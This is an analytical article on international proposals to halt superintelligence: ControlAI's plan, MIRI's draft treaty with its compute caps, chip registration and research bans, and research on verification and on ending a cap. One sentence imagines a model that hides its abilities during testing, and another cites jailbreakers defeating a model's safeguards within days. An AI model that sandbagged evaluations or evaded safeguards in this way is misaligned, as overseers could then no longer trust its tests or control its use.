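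Miotti expects a group of states to adopt the system first, then monitor and sanction countries that stay out or cheat. He says the alternative to cooperation is war, because one country would have to force the others to stop, and forcing a nuclear power is "quite tricky". His examples of successful cooperation include the IAEA, the restrictions on human cloning and the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention is a mixed precedent, since the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining.

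The interviewer also raised the fear that global controls on technology would be authoritarian. Miotti replied that people already accept that nobody may build a nuclear weapon in their backyard. He added that waiting would make the problem worse, because if dangerous models spread to every home, containing them would take far more intrusive surveillance than monitoring a few hundred data centres. For the same reason, he opposes publishing the weights of sufficiently powerful models.

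### Would the plan work in China?

In June 2025 ControlAI and Apart Research, which organises short research competitions on AI safety, invited people to look for weaknesses in the plan. The reference site Longterm Wiki lists the event as a policy sprint. One participant examined how Phase 0 would work in China and concluded that ControlAI had relied on Western assumptions about how governments enforce rules.

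The main problem is the independent regulator. In a one-party state, the regulator answers to the same leadership as the companies it supervises, and it acts when that leadership wants it to. In 2020, for example, China's securities regulator blocked the financial firm Ant Group's public share sale at the last minute, after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised the country's financial regulation. An AI regulator in this position might follow the treaty at first but later, under pressure from a favoured company, overlook an under-reported training run or a test in which a model had hidden its abilities.

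Local officials, whose careers depend on growth and investment, would also do much of the enforcement. When Beijing tried to reduce air pollution between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their industries. This stopped only when the central government sent its own inspectors. Officials in a province with a successful AI company would have similar reasons to help it through a safety assessment.

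The participant expected review boards inside the companies to be too weak to stop anyone. A laboratory might train several models below the licensing threshold, pass its audits and then merge them into a much more capable one. This is less specific to China than the rest of the argument, since an American company could exploit the same gap. Regulators could narrow the gap by counting all the compute used to build the merged model, but they would first have to learn that the models were connected.

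Finally, China's leaders might sign the treaty while they depend on foreign chips and leave it once they can make their own. The participant compared this to North Korea, which stayed in the NPT until it was close to having a bomb, and to the United States, which left a treaty limiting missile defences when it wanted to build them. Phase 1 addresses the risk of defection, but the Phase 0 treaty would already be in force by then. The participant wanted incentives from the start, including access to advanced chips, a real role in GUARD and a guaranteed share of the profits from safe AI.

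The participant still does not conclude that an agreement with China is impossible. China's nuclear regulators belong to ministries led by the Communist Party, yet they have a good safety record and work with IAEA inspectors. The essay therefore recommends giving up on independence and aiming for competence, transparency and outside verification. It also suggests that the United States and its leading AI companies may currently be a bigger obstacle than China.

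Bilge and Dave Kasten of ControlAI gave feedback on a draft. Miotti had partly answered the criticism in 2024, when he said that countries should verify one another's compliance and might not need to trust each other at all. Verification works best for the limits on data centres, because foreign inspectors can count chips whether or not the local regulator is honest. It works much less well for the ban on AIs improving AIs, which depends on what engineers do at their desks, and for safety cases, which depend on a regulator willing to reject them. The criticism is therefore strongest against the parts of the plan that go beyond compute, which ControlAI added because compute limits weren't enough. The prospect of China leaving altogether threatens every part of the plan, as does the prospect of the United States leaving.

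### A narrower request

ControlAI was campaigning on several issues when it published the plan. The description of a podcast episode, *A narrow path to a good future with AI, with Andrea Miotti*, lists deepfakes, the scaling of AI systems and foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT). ControlAI's *Superintelligence Campaign* had begun in June 2024, and the plan was its latest project. Another page, *Our Campaign*, reported British politicians' support for a statement about AI risk and separately recommended the plan as "a potential solution". A politician could therefore back the campaign without endorsing licences, GUARD or a 20-year ban.

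In its 2026 articles, ControlAI asks governments to prohibit superintelligence and leave other AI alone. Its target was the same in 2024, when Miotti agreed in the interview that the group opposed superintelligence and not AI development in general. He expected AI to transform work and education within ten years without superintelligence. The plan's measures, however, went well beyond superintelligence. They would have restricted how companies used ordinary language models in their own research and applied licensing rules to any general system that outperformed remote workers. Miotti also predicted that most labour would be automated during the 20 years, which is hard to reconcile with the licensing test unless narrow systems or GUARD did most of the automating.

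The newer request is easier to explain and threatens fewer existing products, but it doesn't specify how a government would stop superintelligence before anyone built it. ControlAI had to address that question again when it drafted a bill.

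## MIRI's draft agreement to halt superintelligence, 2025

The agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is a full treaty text, unlike ControlAI's plan. Its central limit, a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, is the same as in Miotti and Wasil's 2023 draft, but its other terms go much further. Governments would register nearly every large group of AI chips and forbid some kinds of research. As a last resort, they could bomb a data centre in a country that refused to stop.

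The agreement defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so the agreement relies mainly on another clause, under which members must assume that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, whatever their real purpose.

### The draft that came with the book

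In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. People including members of both houses of Congress asked MIRI what legislation would help, and MIRI responded with *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the book's website. MIRI called the text a starting point and said that the team were not policy experts and had possibly made "some foolish mistakes".

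The November agreement is a revision by the same team. It keeps the FLOP thresholds and the limit on chips, and mostly changes who makes decisions and how much research its members must stop.

| | The book's draft | The November agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 states | the United States and China at first |
| How it decides | usually by majority | by consensus |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | developer reports the run, and silence for 30 days counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in writing |
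| AI research outside machine learning | all restricted | restricted if likely to lead to superintelligence |
| Possible monitoring of researchers | employment and whereabouts | employment |
| Smaller steps first | advises against them | describes a path in six stages |

### Two governments in charge

The book's draft would set up an International Superintelligence Agency, modelled on the body that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Every member state would have a vote at the agency's annual conference. Its council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. In the notes to this draft, MIRI already recognized that governments might not trust an international agency with so much power, and suggested that the United States and China could begin alone and bring in other countries later.

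The November agreement takes that route. Its Executive Council begins with those two members, who must agree on every positive decision. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body (CTB) keeps the chip register, reviews training runs and proposes rule changes. Either government can veto the CTB's decisions. If delay would be dangerous, the CTB's director-general can change a threshold at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it.

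Scher and colleagues start with the United States and China for practical reasons. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Together, the two countries could offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure, and impose sanctions on those that refused to join.

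Other members would have little say. They could suggest amendments, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the United States and China agreed on it. The CTB would also have to give both governments everything it learned, including, for example, a French company's declaration of a training run. According to the paper, the other permanent members of the Security Council, and other wealthy or well-armed states, would join only if the terms suited them, so it leaves the Council's membership open to negotiation. Under the consensus rule, each new Council member would gain a veto.

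The vetoes would also let China and the United States block inspections of their own sites, because a challenge inspection needs consensus in the November agreement but only a majority in the book's draft. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence services.

Taiwan needs separate treatment, because TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processor chips and China claims the island as its territory. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan considers itself bound by the principles of the NPT without being a party to it, and accepts international nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. They suggest a similar arrangement for AI chips.

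### Limits on training

Below 10^22 FLOP, developers could train models without telling anyone. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would first have to report its code, data and expected compute. US and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would then both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on the CTB's approved list. The CTB could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it found worrying abilities. Above 10^24, training would be illegal unless the CTB granted an exception, for example for self-driving vehicles or medical technology.

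The book's draft is less strict about the middle range, where a developer can begin after 30 days if the agency has neither replied nor asked for more time. MIRI defended this as a way to keep some of the benefits of medium-sized models and still be able to stop dangerous ones. Under the November rules, a Chinese inspector could refuse an American drug company's run, or an American inspector could refuse a Chinese company's, without having to show that the model was dangerous.

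Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. They set the monitoring threshold at 10^22 because models trained with that much compute have so far appeared harmless, and because hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident. Inspecting runs above the threshold would also show the CTB how capable models trained with a given amount of compute can be, so that it could lower the limits if necessary.

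MIRI set the cap at 10^24 FLOP because it expects models below that level to be safe with the algorithms of mid-2025, and it wanted some margin for better algorithms. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need. If the cap is too low, the world loses some useful models, but if it is too high, MIRI thinks everyone could die.

The agreement also fixes a gap in the 2023 draft, whose counting rule covered only 32-bit operations. Officials would count either the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so operations on shorter numbers would still count in full.

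Arms-control treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. Under START I, the United States and the Soviet Union each had to retire more than 4,000 nuclear warheads.

### The cap compared with existing models

Scher and colleagues describe the cap as slightly below the compute used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, an efficient Chinese model. The description doesn't fit the largest American models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

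| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute | Multiple of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 40 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 500 |

According to MIRI, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The cap would limit training runs to less than a tenth of the compute used for GPT-4.

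The gap in ability is smaller than the gap in compute. If DeepSeek-V3 was near the state of the art, it reached that level with less than a hundredth of the compute that Epoch estimates for Grok 4. Developers could still train useful models under the cap, and they would lose less ability than the factor of 500 suggests. But the cap becomes less safe as training methods become more efficient.

### Models already built

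ChatGPT and similar services could continue with their existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models were above the cap as of mid-2025, and they see no feasible way to stop people from using the many whose weights are public. The November agreement would let people keep and run models above the cap but limit further training, whereas Miotti and Wasil's draft would have made it illegal even to possess one.

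It does this through a separate limit on post-training, which is any training of a model after its initial, general training. The agreement also counts all further training of models that predate it as post-training, and it bans any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. The commentary explains the purpose of this limit, which is to prevent large modifications, more fully than its exact size. For Llama 3.1 405B, the usual rule of thumb gives:

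10^23 ÷ (6 × 4.05 × 10^11) ≈ 4 × 10^10 tokens

Meta could therefore train the model on about 40 billion more tokens, compared with more than 15 trillion in its original training. That would be more than enough to add recent news or specialist documents. As worded, the limit applies to each run, so a developer might try to split longer training into several runs. But any run above 10^22 would need approval, and the inspectors could refuse the later ones.

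People could keep using existing models only if the CTB could confirm that the chips were doing permitted work. Otherwise, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues wrote the agreement on the assumption that existing models are too weak to contribute much to building superintelligence, which they thought was true in August 2025. They warn that once a model can automate much of AI research, governments will have to control how people use it as well as how developers train it, which would require more invasive measures. Governments would therefore have to rewrite more of the draft the longer they wait.

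### Sixteen chips

Training limits would achieve little if developers could secretly break them, so the agreement also regulates hardware. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Owners could keep smaller clusters anywhere, without monitoring.

Suppose that someone runs 16 H100s at 40% of their top speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s each:

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s

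10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^6 seconds, or about 18 days

10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

Scher and colleagues assume 50% efficiency and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and get 7.3 days to reach the approval threshold and two years to reach the cap. Under either set of assumptions, someone with an undeclared cluster could easily do a run that needs approval but would take years to reach the cap. The post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP is less protected, because the same cluster would reach it in about six months at the slower rate or about ten weeks at the faster one.

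Cost was another reason for choosing 16. That many H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so the rule would affect few private individuals. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. Data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably are too, but clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The CTB might still have to lower the limit to eight, which the book gives as clearly safe.

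An owner could try to evade the limit by dividing chips between buildings. Ten sets of 16, working together perfectly, would reach the cap in about six months. The agreement therefore treats chips as a single cluster if they work on a task together or have connections faster than 25 gigabits per second, which is more than internet connections outside data centres provide. The November version adds a memory limit. A cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s, needs monitoring however slow its chips are. This makes it harder to train a model across many small clusters that each stay within the speed limit.

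### Registering and moving the chips

Each government would have 120 days to find all clusters above the limit and bring them into declared facilities. Owners would keep their chips. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where it was, under monitoring. The owner of a small cluster might have to send the chips to a larger facility and use them remotely. Three eight-chip servers in one university building would trigger this duty. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction.

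Scher and colleagues give a slower timetable in an appendix. Authorities would monitor clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents from the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth, but would need two years to account for the smallest. Because a few large facilities hold most of the world's AI chips, the early stages would cover most of the capacity.

The CTB would track each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The November version also allows the Council to limit annual production. Without a limit, a country could stockpile chips, leave the agreement and immediately start a dangerous project.

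A stricter agreement would require countries to destroy the chips. Governments would have much more time to react, because a country that wanted to build superintelligence might need a decade or more to rebuild the industry. Scher and colleagues decided against this because existing AI is useful and they think governments can track the hardware. Someone who shares their view of the danger but is less confident that tracking would work could reasonably prefer destruction.

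### Research that would have to stop

To keep the cap and the monitoring effective, the agreement would restrict research into algorithms and chips. The restrictions would cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips, which is much of NVIDIA's business. The CTB would divide this work into controlled research, which governments would supervise, and prohibited research, which nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish.

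Researchers could keep working on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, as long as they did not advance AI's general abilities. The two would be hard to separate. For example, Google researchers first tested the transformer, the design behind today's language models, mainly on machine translation. The agreement would require each country to set up a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries of this kind.

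Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about making nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. American courts have never settled whether this rule is compatible with freedom of speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A similar rule for AI would be harder to apply because many people outside government already have the relevant knowledge.

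National agencies would keep in touch with researchers in related fields and punish violations. The leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff by the paper's estimate, and probably only hundreds of them are essential to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Governments could probably keep track of the 5,000, but a new approach to AI might need only a few people with ordinary computers, who might not be in that group. The paper also suggests offering jobs to researchers whose work becomes illegal, as an international centre did for Soviet nuclear scientists from 1994.

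### States that stay outside

Countries that did not join would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines for making them. They would need the CTB's authorisation to buy other advanced chips, such as those in phones. They could rent AI chips in member countries, under monitoring, but members could end this access. The right to own AI chips is therefore one of the main incentives to join.

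Article XII covers attempts by outsiders or members to build superintelligence despite these restrictions. Members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or in an emergency, a single member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. It would have to use only necessary and proportionate force, publish its reasons, stop once the threat was over and annex no territory. The other members would promise not to retaliate. The precedents include Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

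Scher and colleagues argue that states may use force against such a threat whatever a treaty says, and that explicit rules would strengthen deterrence and help prevent abuse. But the assumption about developers' motives makes the article very broad. If a company in a non-member country trained an ordinary chatbot with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, members would have to assume it was trying to build superintelligence, and its data centre could become a target.

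The company's government would never have agreed to this. A treaty cannot take away the rights of states that have not joined, so the attack could still be illegal under general international law. The Council would review every use of force, but because it decides by consensus, the United States and China could presumably each block a finding against themselves.

### States that leave

Under the November agreement, a member could withdraw on the same grounds as in Miotti and Wasil's draft, but with 12 months' notice instead of six. During that time, it would have to hand over or disable every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, along with its advanced chip-making equipment. After leaving, it could not buy replacements and would still be subject to Article XII. Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties.

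The terms would be hardest to enforce in the most important case, when a state leaves in order to build superintelligence, because that state would have every reason to keep its chips. If it were China or the United States, the other parties would have to decide whether to attack data centres belonging to a nuclear power. The paper acknowledges the problem and notes that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the NPT.

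The paper also mentions stronger measures that the draft agreement leaves out. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Chips could require regular approval from several governments to keep working, or members could put important data centres in third countries. These measures would make withdrawal less dangerous, but they would also let a rival government disrupt a country's AI services during an unrelated dispute.

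### Political will and other concessions

Scher and colleagues write that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They offer the draft as a long-term goal for AI policy and as something for leaders to have ready if their views change. In its May 2026 summary, MIRI adds that policies often gain political support suddenly, and suggests that a crisis, a near miss or public pressure could cause this. Any of these might persuade one government, but the agreement requires two rival governments to be persuaded at about the same time.

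The team also became more open to gradual progress. In the notes to the book's draft, MIRI advised against taking smaller steps first because it thought the situation was already out of control. The November paper sets out such steps as a hypothetical path but does not recommend them.

The United States would give up its lead in AI, and inspections could expose sensitive information. The design also assumes that developers will continue to need large amounts of compute to improve AI, but Scher and colleagues see early signs that this may be changing. They say the agreement could fail if a country outside it, or a member government with a secret project, built superintelligence anyway. Leaders who suspected a secret project might have to weigh that danger against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

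### Could these powers serve authoritarian rule?

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse their powers to centralise AI infrastructure, monitor training runs and track researchers. A government could label inconvenient research as dangerous, or use its records on researchers to watch its critics. This concern is stronger because China, one of the two governments in charge, is already a one-party state, and because the halt might last for decades.

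They reply that the present course carries a much greater risk of authoritarian rule. If someone built an aligned superintelligence, it might give its owner unrivalled economic and military power. A private company would probably build it with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control. A halt would give governments time to create institutions that could prevent this. They also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They suggest that narrow legal powers, international control and transparency could reduce the risk of abuse.

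This comparison assumes that developers will succeed in aligning a superintelligence, which the rest of the paper treats as doubtful. If they fail, the paper predicts human extinction, and who controls the superintelligence no longer matters. The reply is therefore most relevant to people who are more optimistic about alignment. They have reason to worry about a handful of people controlling a superintelligence, but they might prefer strict public oversight of AI companies to a halt. The reply compares the agreement only with the present course, not with such oversight.

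The November version is milder than the book's draft in some respects. In its earlier notes on punishing forbidden research, MIRI suggested a US law that allowed the death penalty for sharing nuclear secrets with treasonous intent as a possible template. The later commentary cites that law's fines and prison terms, but still mentions that treason can bring heavier punishment. Both versions suggest that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

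Both also protect whistleblowers. Members could not retaliate against someone who reported a hidden data centre, and would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A researcher whom a government falsely accused of forbidden work would have much less protection. Each government would set its own penalties, which would have to be proportionate but severe enough to deter others. The home government could supervise when foreign inspectors interviewed the researcher. Only member states could bring a dispute to the Council, so the researcher would need a foreign government to take up the case.

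## Could a halt be verified, how long would a fixed cap hold, and how would it end?

MIRI's agreement asks the United States and China to stop developing their most advanced technology while each suspects the other of continuing in secret. Each would therefore want *verification*, meaning ways to check that the other is keeping to the rules. Aaron Scher, the agreement's first author, had surveyed the options a year earlier in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheat is a government with physical access to its own chips and billions of dollars to spend on hiding a violation. They also assume strong political will for an agreement, like the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, but worldwide. Their survey therefore covers whether governments that wanted a halt could check on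 one another, not whether they would want one.

### Finding the chips

Governments would have to find the AI chips before they could check what the chips were doing. The basic method needs no new technology. Owners declare their chips, and inspectors check a sample against a register and use cameras and guarded exits to confirm that nobody removes any. The IAEA already monitors nuclear material in a similar way, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to Scher and colleagues. These checks can establish that declared chips are where they should be, but they can't detect undeclared ones.

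To find undeclared chips, Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on the supply chain. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory. Existing chips are harder to trace because there are millions of them and, as far as Scher and Thiergart know, nobody has kept a central record. Satellites can spot a large building under construction but probably can't show whether it will hold AI chips. Scher and Thiergart think a search for secret data centres might work if it only had to find those with more than 50,000 chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues gave a figure of about 10,000, which is still far above the 16 H100s that their agreement lets owners keep undeclared.

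Chips could eventually report their own location. Servers around the world would send each chip a message and time the reply, which gives the chip's maximum possible distance from each server. The chip would identify itself with a secret key, but current chips probably can't protect that key from a determined government.

### Checking what the chips are doing

A chip does much the same arithmetic whether it is training a model or running a finished one. Inspectors could already tell the difference by reading the code, but the code and weights might be among a government's most closely guarded secrets. Switching the chips off is easy to verify but wasteful. Most other methods try to rule out a banned training run while revealing less than the code would.

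The most promising near-term method of verification is to limit the connections between chips. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange huge amounts of data. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, and only text has to go in and out. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. They would not need to see any code. The limits might rule out some legitimate uses, such as generating video, and could become ineffective if methods for training across scattered sites improve.

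An operator could also keep a detailed record of its chips' work, and a data centre that both sides trusted would repeat small parts of that work to confirm that it took place. The operator would then have to show that the chips had too little time left for a banned run. This gets harder as the number of chips grows. At 40% of their top speed, 1,000 H100s can do about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, nearly 13 times MIRI's cap. To rule out a single run above the cap, the operator would have to account for about 92% of that capacity. With 10,000 chips, the figure is over 99%.

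The records are unlikely to be that exact. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a declared run of 10^25 FLOP might take 1.5 × 10^25. Connection limits avoid this problem because they make large training runs impractical even if the records are inaccurate.

| Method | What it can establish | Estimated time until ready, from November 2024 |
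|---|---|---|
| Register and physical count | declared chips are where the owner says | under 1 year |
| Monitored exits | declared chips stay there | under 2 years |
| Satellite images | someone is building a large facility | under 1 year |
| Location reports from chips | roughly where a chip is | 2–4 years |
| Limits on connections | a group of chips cannot join a large training run | under 1 year |
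| Power and network readings, compared with a checked baseline | chips are probably doing approved work | under 2 years |
| Repeating samples of declared work | the declared work took place | 1–5 years |
| Secure processor attached to each chip | what the chip is doing, with power to restrict it | 2–5 years |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | almost anything, if someone who knows talks | under 1 year |

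Secure hardware may arrive later than earlier estimates suggested. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on it and still expected it to be two to five years away.

The conditional AI safety treaty would also need a way to check that developers are running the same model the auditors tested, since its audits would not be useful otherwise. Secure areas on a chip could confirm this, and Scher and Thiergart expected the method to take one to four years to develop. They were less hopeful about the tests themselves, which may not reveal everything a model can do.

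They think governments could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement even very soon, because inspectors with enough access can make up for missing technology. This is a good answer to the objection that a halt has to wait for better chips, but a weaker one to the worry about undeclared chips, since all the methods for checking a chip's work require inspectors to find it first or its owner to have fitted secure hardware.

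### Research leaves fewer traces

A better training method, unlike a large stock of chips, may begin as only an idea and a few pages of code. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had come up with about half of them using less than the capacity of eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. Scher knows of no technique that could reliably find every cluster of that size. MIRI's agreement does not require finding them, since clusters and training runs of that size fall below its limits.

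Researchers often need larger experiments, which are easier to detect. Many ideas that work in a small test fail at full scale, and some of the most important ones show their full benefit only in large runs. A secret group might therefore find plenty of ideas but struggle to learn which ones matter. It is unclear from the public evidence how much a shortage of compute would slow the group down.

Scher lists 28 measures for verifying a halt, though five of them, such as leaders publicly telling their officials to comply, are not verification in the usual sense. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best means of finding secret projects. Governments could pay for information, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

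Intelligence agencies have a mixed record of detecting weapons programmes. Scher cites a 2004 British review of intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, which was held after agencies wrongly believed that Iraq had such weapons. He thinks AI research would be harder to detect than weapons programmes because it needs few chips and leaves little other physical trace. A false alarm could also be dangerous under MIRI's agreement, which allows members to attack a data centre as a last resort.

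For organisations that inspectors already know about, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI system could read all of a company's code and report only what looked like forbidden research, so human inspectors would not see the rest. The inspectors would still have to confirm that the system had checked everything and that nobody had fooled it. They could also review the code for large training runs. If it contained an important method that nobody had published, someone had probably done forbidden research, and the inspectors could at least keep the results off the largest clusters. Testing new models for unexplained improvements would give a weaker signal, enough to start an investigation but not to prove a violation.

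AI systems that can do research would weaken several of these checks. A secret project would need fewer human experts, so fewer people might report it. Connection limits would help less because they are designed to let people run finished models, which could do the forbidden research. But closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement enters into force.

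He is unsure how easy it would be to verify a research ban, and sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism. Secret data centres are the hardest problem, and none of the 28 measures reliably solves it. He leaves the design of safeguards against misuse of these measures to later work.

### How fast a fixed cap would weaken

Because algorithms keep improving, a run at the cap of 10^24 FLOP achieves more every year. If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, a run at the cap after *t* years is worth

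10^24 × r^t FLOP

at the efficiency of the year in which the cap began. Scher and colleagues use a rate of 3 times a year, from research that Ho and colleagues published in 2024. The table also shows a rate of 6.

| Years since the cap began | Value of a run at the cap, at 3 times a year | At 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
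| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^27 |

If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 3 each year, then after five years developers could do under the cap what once took 243 times as much compute. If it falls by a factor of 6, they could do what once took 7,776 times as much. Grok 4's training run used about 500 times as much compute as the cap allows. Developers could match its results under the cap in less than six years at the lower rate, or about three and a half years at the higher one.

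These rates are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Over five years, that range would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 20 to 4,100. The rate in the 6-times column is slightly faster than the fastest in that range. Their estimate also comes from a period when training runs were growing rapidly. Scher cites later work suggesting that some major improvements depend on scale, so they might be less useful to developers under a cap.

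Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Another advance like that could weaken the cap with little warning, and a completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that the cap would hardly matter.

Governments could respond by lowering the cap. To offset five years of threefold annual progress, they would have to lower it to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, below the level at which MIRI's agreement starts to monitor training. A single H100 could complete a run of that size in about four months. With sixfold annual progress, the cap would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, and the same chip would need less than four days. Inspectors would have to track individual chips and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that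 this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were. They therefore want to restrict research as well, so that the cap does not have to keep falling.

A research ban could make the cap last much longer. Scher guesses that if advanced AI research became a crime, the effort going into it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If it fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, five years would bring only six months' worth of progress, and the cap would weaken by a factor of 1.7 instead of 243. Progress would probably slow by less than that, since large research efforts duplicate a lot of work, and AI systems could replace some of the missing researchers. Even so, the calculation is a strong argument that a compute cap alone is not enough for a halt. It also means that how long the cap lasts depends mostly on the research ban, which is the hardest rule to verify.

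### What would have to be true before the cap could rise

Drafters have given more thought to imposing limits than to lifting them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for a precedent in earlier treaties on weapons and the environment, but none of them defined a success that would end the treaty. They mostly covered how a dissatisfied member could leave. Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed on a compute cap, and asks what conditions should be met before they raise it.

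Finke thinks a good condition should above all track the real level of risk. It should also, in order of importance, leave governments room to change their minds, be easy to verify and have worked in earlier treaties. What counts as the real level of risk depends on what the members want to prevent. Finke doesn't match every aim to a condition, but his suggestions fit the following four aims.

| Aim of the cap | Possible condition for raising it | Difficulty |
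|---|---|---|
| Keep AI under human control | researchers can fully explain a capable model's outputs, or prove that it meets safety requirements | there is no agreed test for a full explanation, and many developers think proof is out of reach |
| Prevent catastrophic misuse | a capable model withstands determined attempts to make it produce harmful output | in one open challenge, several people defeated a model's safeguards on all ten test cases within five days |
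| Limit job losses and international conflict | each government submits a plan for dealing with advanced AI at home and abroad | a government can submit a plan that doesn't work |
| End the race between developers | the members create a joint global project | governments would have to accept a body that might become more powerful than any of them |

Finke considers none of these conditions sufficient by itself. Simpler conditions are easier to check but less informative. Anyone can verify that five years have passed, for example, but that doesn't show that AI has become safer. Several years without a serious AI accident would be only weak evidence of safety, because the cap itself might have prevented accidents.

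Members could instead leave the decision to a council of experts, which is one way to apply the "scientific consensus" in the Future of Life Institute's statement. They would still have to agree on what to ask the council. It might estimate the chance of extinction over the next 25 years with and without the cap, or judge whether researchers had solved a fixed list of problems. A government could accept the council's answer and still oppose lifting the cap because it was more worried about unemployment.

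### When members want different things

Governments can support a halt for different reasons, which makes a coalition easier to build. Those differences become a problem when the members have to decide whether to lift the halt.

Governments that join for different reasons may disagree about when to lift the cap. Suppose one joins because it fears losing control of AI, and another because it fears mass unemployment. Six years later, researchers find a reliable way to align advanced systems. The first government no longer has a reason to keep the cap and wants the economic benefits of lifting it. The second is more worried than before, because companies can now safely build the systems that will replace its workers. Both have kept to the agreement, so inspections can't settle the dispute. Companies that would profit from lifting the cap would also work to technically satisfy any condition for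 ending it, and Finke expects that some of the cap's supporters might try to keep it after the danger had passed.

Finke would postpone choosing the conditions for raising the cap. The cap would last five years, and a new organisation would use that time to propose conditions. These would have to cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, so that no member's main concern was left out. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. This answers the objection that governments can't start until they know exactly how they will finish. But Finke ranks accuracy as the most important quality in a condition, and his own choice has no accuracy rating because nobody knows what the organisation would propose.

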